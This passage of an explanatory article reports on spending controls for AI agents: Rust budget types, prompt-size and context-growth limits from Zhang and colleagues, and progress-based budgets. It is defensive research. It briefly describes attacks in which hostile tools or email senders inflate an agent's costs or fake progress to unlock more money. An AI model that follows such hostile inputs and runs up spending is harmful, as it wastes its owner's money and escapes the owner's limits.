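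Smaller top-ups, like Albergotti's $5, give the owner more chances to notice a problem, but only if someone is watching. Larger top-ups make the first unnoticed charge more expensive. Whatever their size, the potential loss is unlimited unless the owner also limits the number of top-ups. With a limit of three a month, Jenkins's account could have added at most $3,000 automatically.

An owner who turns top-ups off accepts that the agent may stop halfway through useful work. Asking for approval, as Maxio's employees have to, is a compromise, because the work pauses and can continue if someone decides it is worth the money. This works well for an employee at a desk, but an agent that answers mail overnight might have to wait until morning for approval.

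### Reserving money before each call

Many budget checks happen after a model call, when the cost is known, so the last call can take the total over the limit. Khan proposes a Rust budget type that reserves a cautious estimate of the cost before each call, and refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. After the call, the program can return the unused part of the reservation.

A simple counter can also keep an agent within the limit. In 30 trials with one agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates never let it go over, and neither did the Rust version.

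A spending limit can fail when an agent divides work among several others. Suppose a coordinating agent has $1 left and starts ten agents at the same time. If each checks the shared balance before any of them has recorded its spending, each finds $1 available, and together they could spend $10. In Khan's test, a carelessly written Python version exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Three carefully written alternatives, including a Python counter that let only one agent change the balance at a time, never did.

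Khan's version makes this mistake hard to make. It treats a budget as a value that code can use up but not copy. To start ten agents, the programmer has to divide the dollar among them, perhaps ten cents each, and can't use the original dollar again. Rust's compiler rejects code that copies a budget, spends the same one twice or uses it after giving it away, so these errors are caught before the program runs.

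The compiler can't guarantee the amount on the bill, which depends on arithmetic at runtime, high enough estimates and the provider's usage reports. Khan found no violations of the cap in 160 live tests at different temperature settings. But providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For reasoning models, Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's own reasoning limits, with the budget type as a second layer.

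The default method estimates cautiously, reserving four to six times what calls actually cost. With ten cents left, the program might therefore refuse a call that would cost only two cents. More exact estimates remove almost all of the excess but add about one to two seconds before each call. None of the 21 sub-projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so their developers couldn't simply switch the protection on.

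### Four controls on growing conversations

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues combine a spending cap with three controls that can stop an attack earlier. The agent's program checks all four before it sends tool results back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

| Control | When the program stops the run |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | Above 20,000 tokens in a turn or 50,000 in a session |
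| Context growth | The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 if that is over three times the first prompt |
| Repeated calls | More than five consecutive turns with tools, three calls in a turn or 15 calls in total |
| Total spend | Above $0.10 |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks that had lasted more than one turn, and each setting stopped all 41. The growth control contributed the most. They also tested one example of each of the six attack types with one control turned off at a time. Without the growth control, five of the six attacks ran for two to four more turns and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another control stopped them.

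A recorded attack doesn't change in response to a defense, so Zhang and colleagues constructed seven sequences that took the thresholds into account, for example by growing slowly or producing long outputs. The controls stopped all seven, at a cost of at most $0.105. These tests were also offline. In live tests, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

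The controls can also stop legitimate work. The growth control reacted to only two of 1,050 harmless test runs, but the moderate limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows, which needed eight to 12 steps. When the researchers made that limit depend on how much the context was growing, it interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of controls still stopped every recorded attack. The $0.10 spending cap then stopped seven of the 60 workflows.

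These limits would be too low for a typical OpenClaw agent. With 10,000 tokens of fixed material in every call, another 10,000 tokens of conversation would bring the prompt to the limit for a turn. A single 20,000-token email would exceed both the size and growth limits, even if it was a contract the owner had asked the agent to read. Zhang and colleagues advise against copying their settings and recommend limits suited to each deployment.

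### Spending more only after progress

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce interruptions by releasing more money as a task advanced. A session started with a limit of $0.10. In the main test, the program raised the limit to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, leaving money for the final answer. The program checked each milestone itself, in order, and didn't count statements from the model or a tool that the work was going well.

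The test used one model, Mistral Small 4, which completed 22 of 24 tasks under this progress-based policy and 13 under a fixed $0.10 cap. The fixed cap caused the nine interruptions mentioned earlier, and the progress-based policy caused none. The average cost per session was 9.9 cents under the fixed cap and 11.3 cents under the progress-based policy.

Part of the difference may come from caching. The researchers ran every task under both policies and alternated which came first, and the second run could benefit from text the provider had already stored. Under the fixed cap, the agent completed four of 12 tasks when that run came first and nine of 12 when it came second. Under the progress-based policy, it completed 11 of 12 in either position, so the gap was only two tasks when the fixed cap went second.

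One policy also had a larger budget in the comparison. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks, but the comparison didn't include one. The progress checks would still be useful because they could limit spending to $0.10 during an attack that achieved nothing. The test contained no attacks, so it doesn't measure that benefit.

A hostile tool can't unlock more money just by claiming progress. In the experiment, the program knew the milestones and correct answers in advance, so faking progress would have meant producing the right facts in the right order. An email agent usually has no such list for a stranger's request. The owner could define general milestones, such as saving a draft or finding a free time in the calendar, but a sender could get the agent to reach them without doing anything useful for the owner. A sender could also fake the result of a check that relied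 on a web page they controlled.

A request for a long comparison of documents, as in the earlier example, would unlock the extra money without faked progress. The final ceiling still limits the damage. If each of 245 daily sessions could spend up to $0.16 instead of $0.10, the daily maximum would rise from $24.50 to $39.20, apart from any overshoot on the last call. An owner could also let only approved senders unlock the extra money.

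Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public code repositories for limits on tokens, request rates, repeated calls and spending. The repositories were for servers and connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools. A pattern search found at least one of these limits in 71 repositories (1.9 percent) and all four in none. Manual checks of 20 positive and 20 negative results agreed with the search.

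The scan mostly covered the tools' side of the connection, so the low figure doesn't show that 98 percent of agents lack limits. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent's own program should enforce the controls because only that program has access to the task and the budget. A tool server may have no spending cap because it has no access to the owner's bill. The scan does show that owners shouldn't count on the tools they connect to stop an expensive run.
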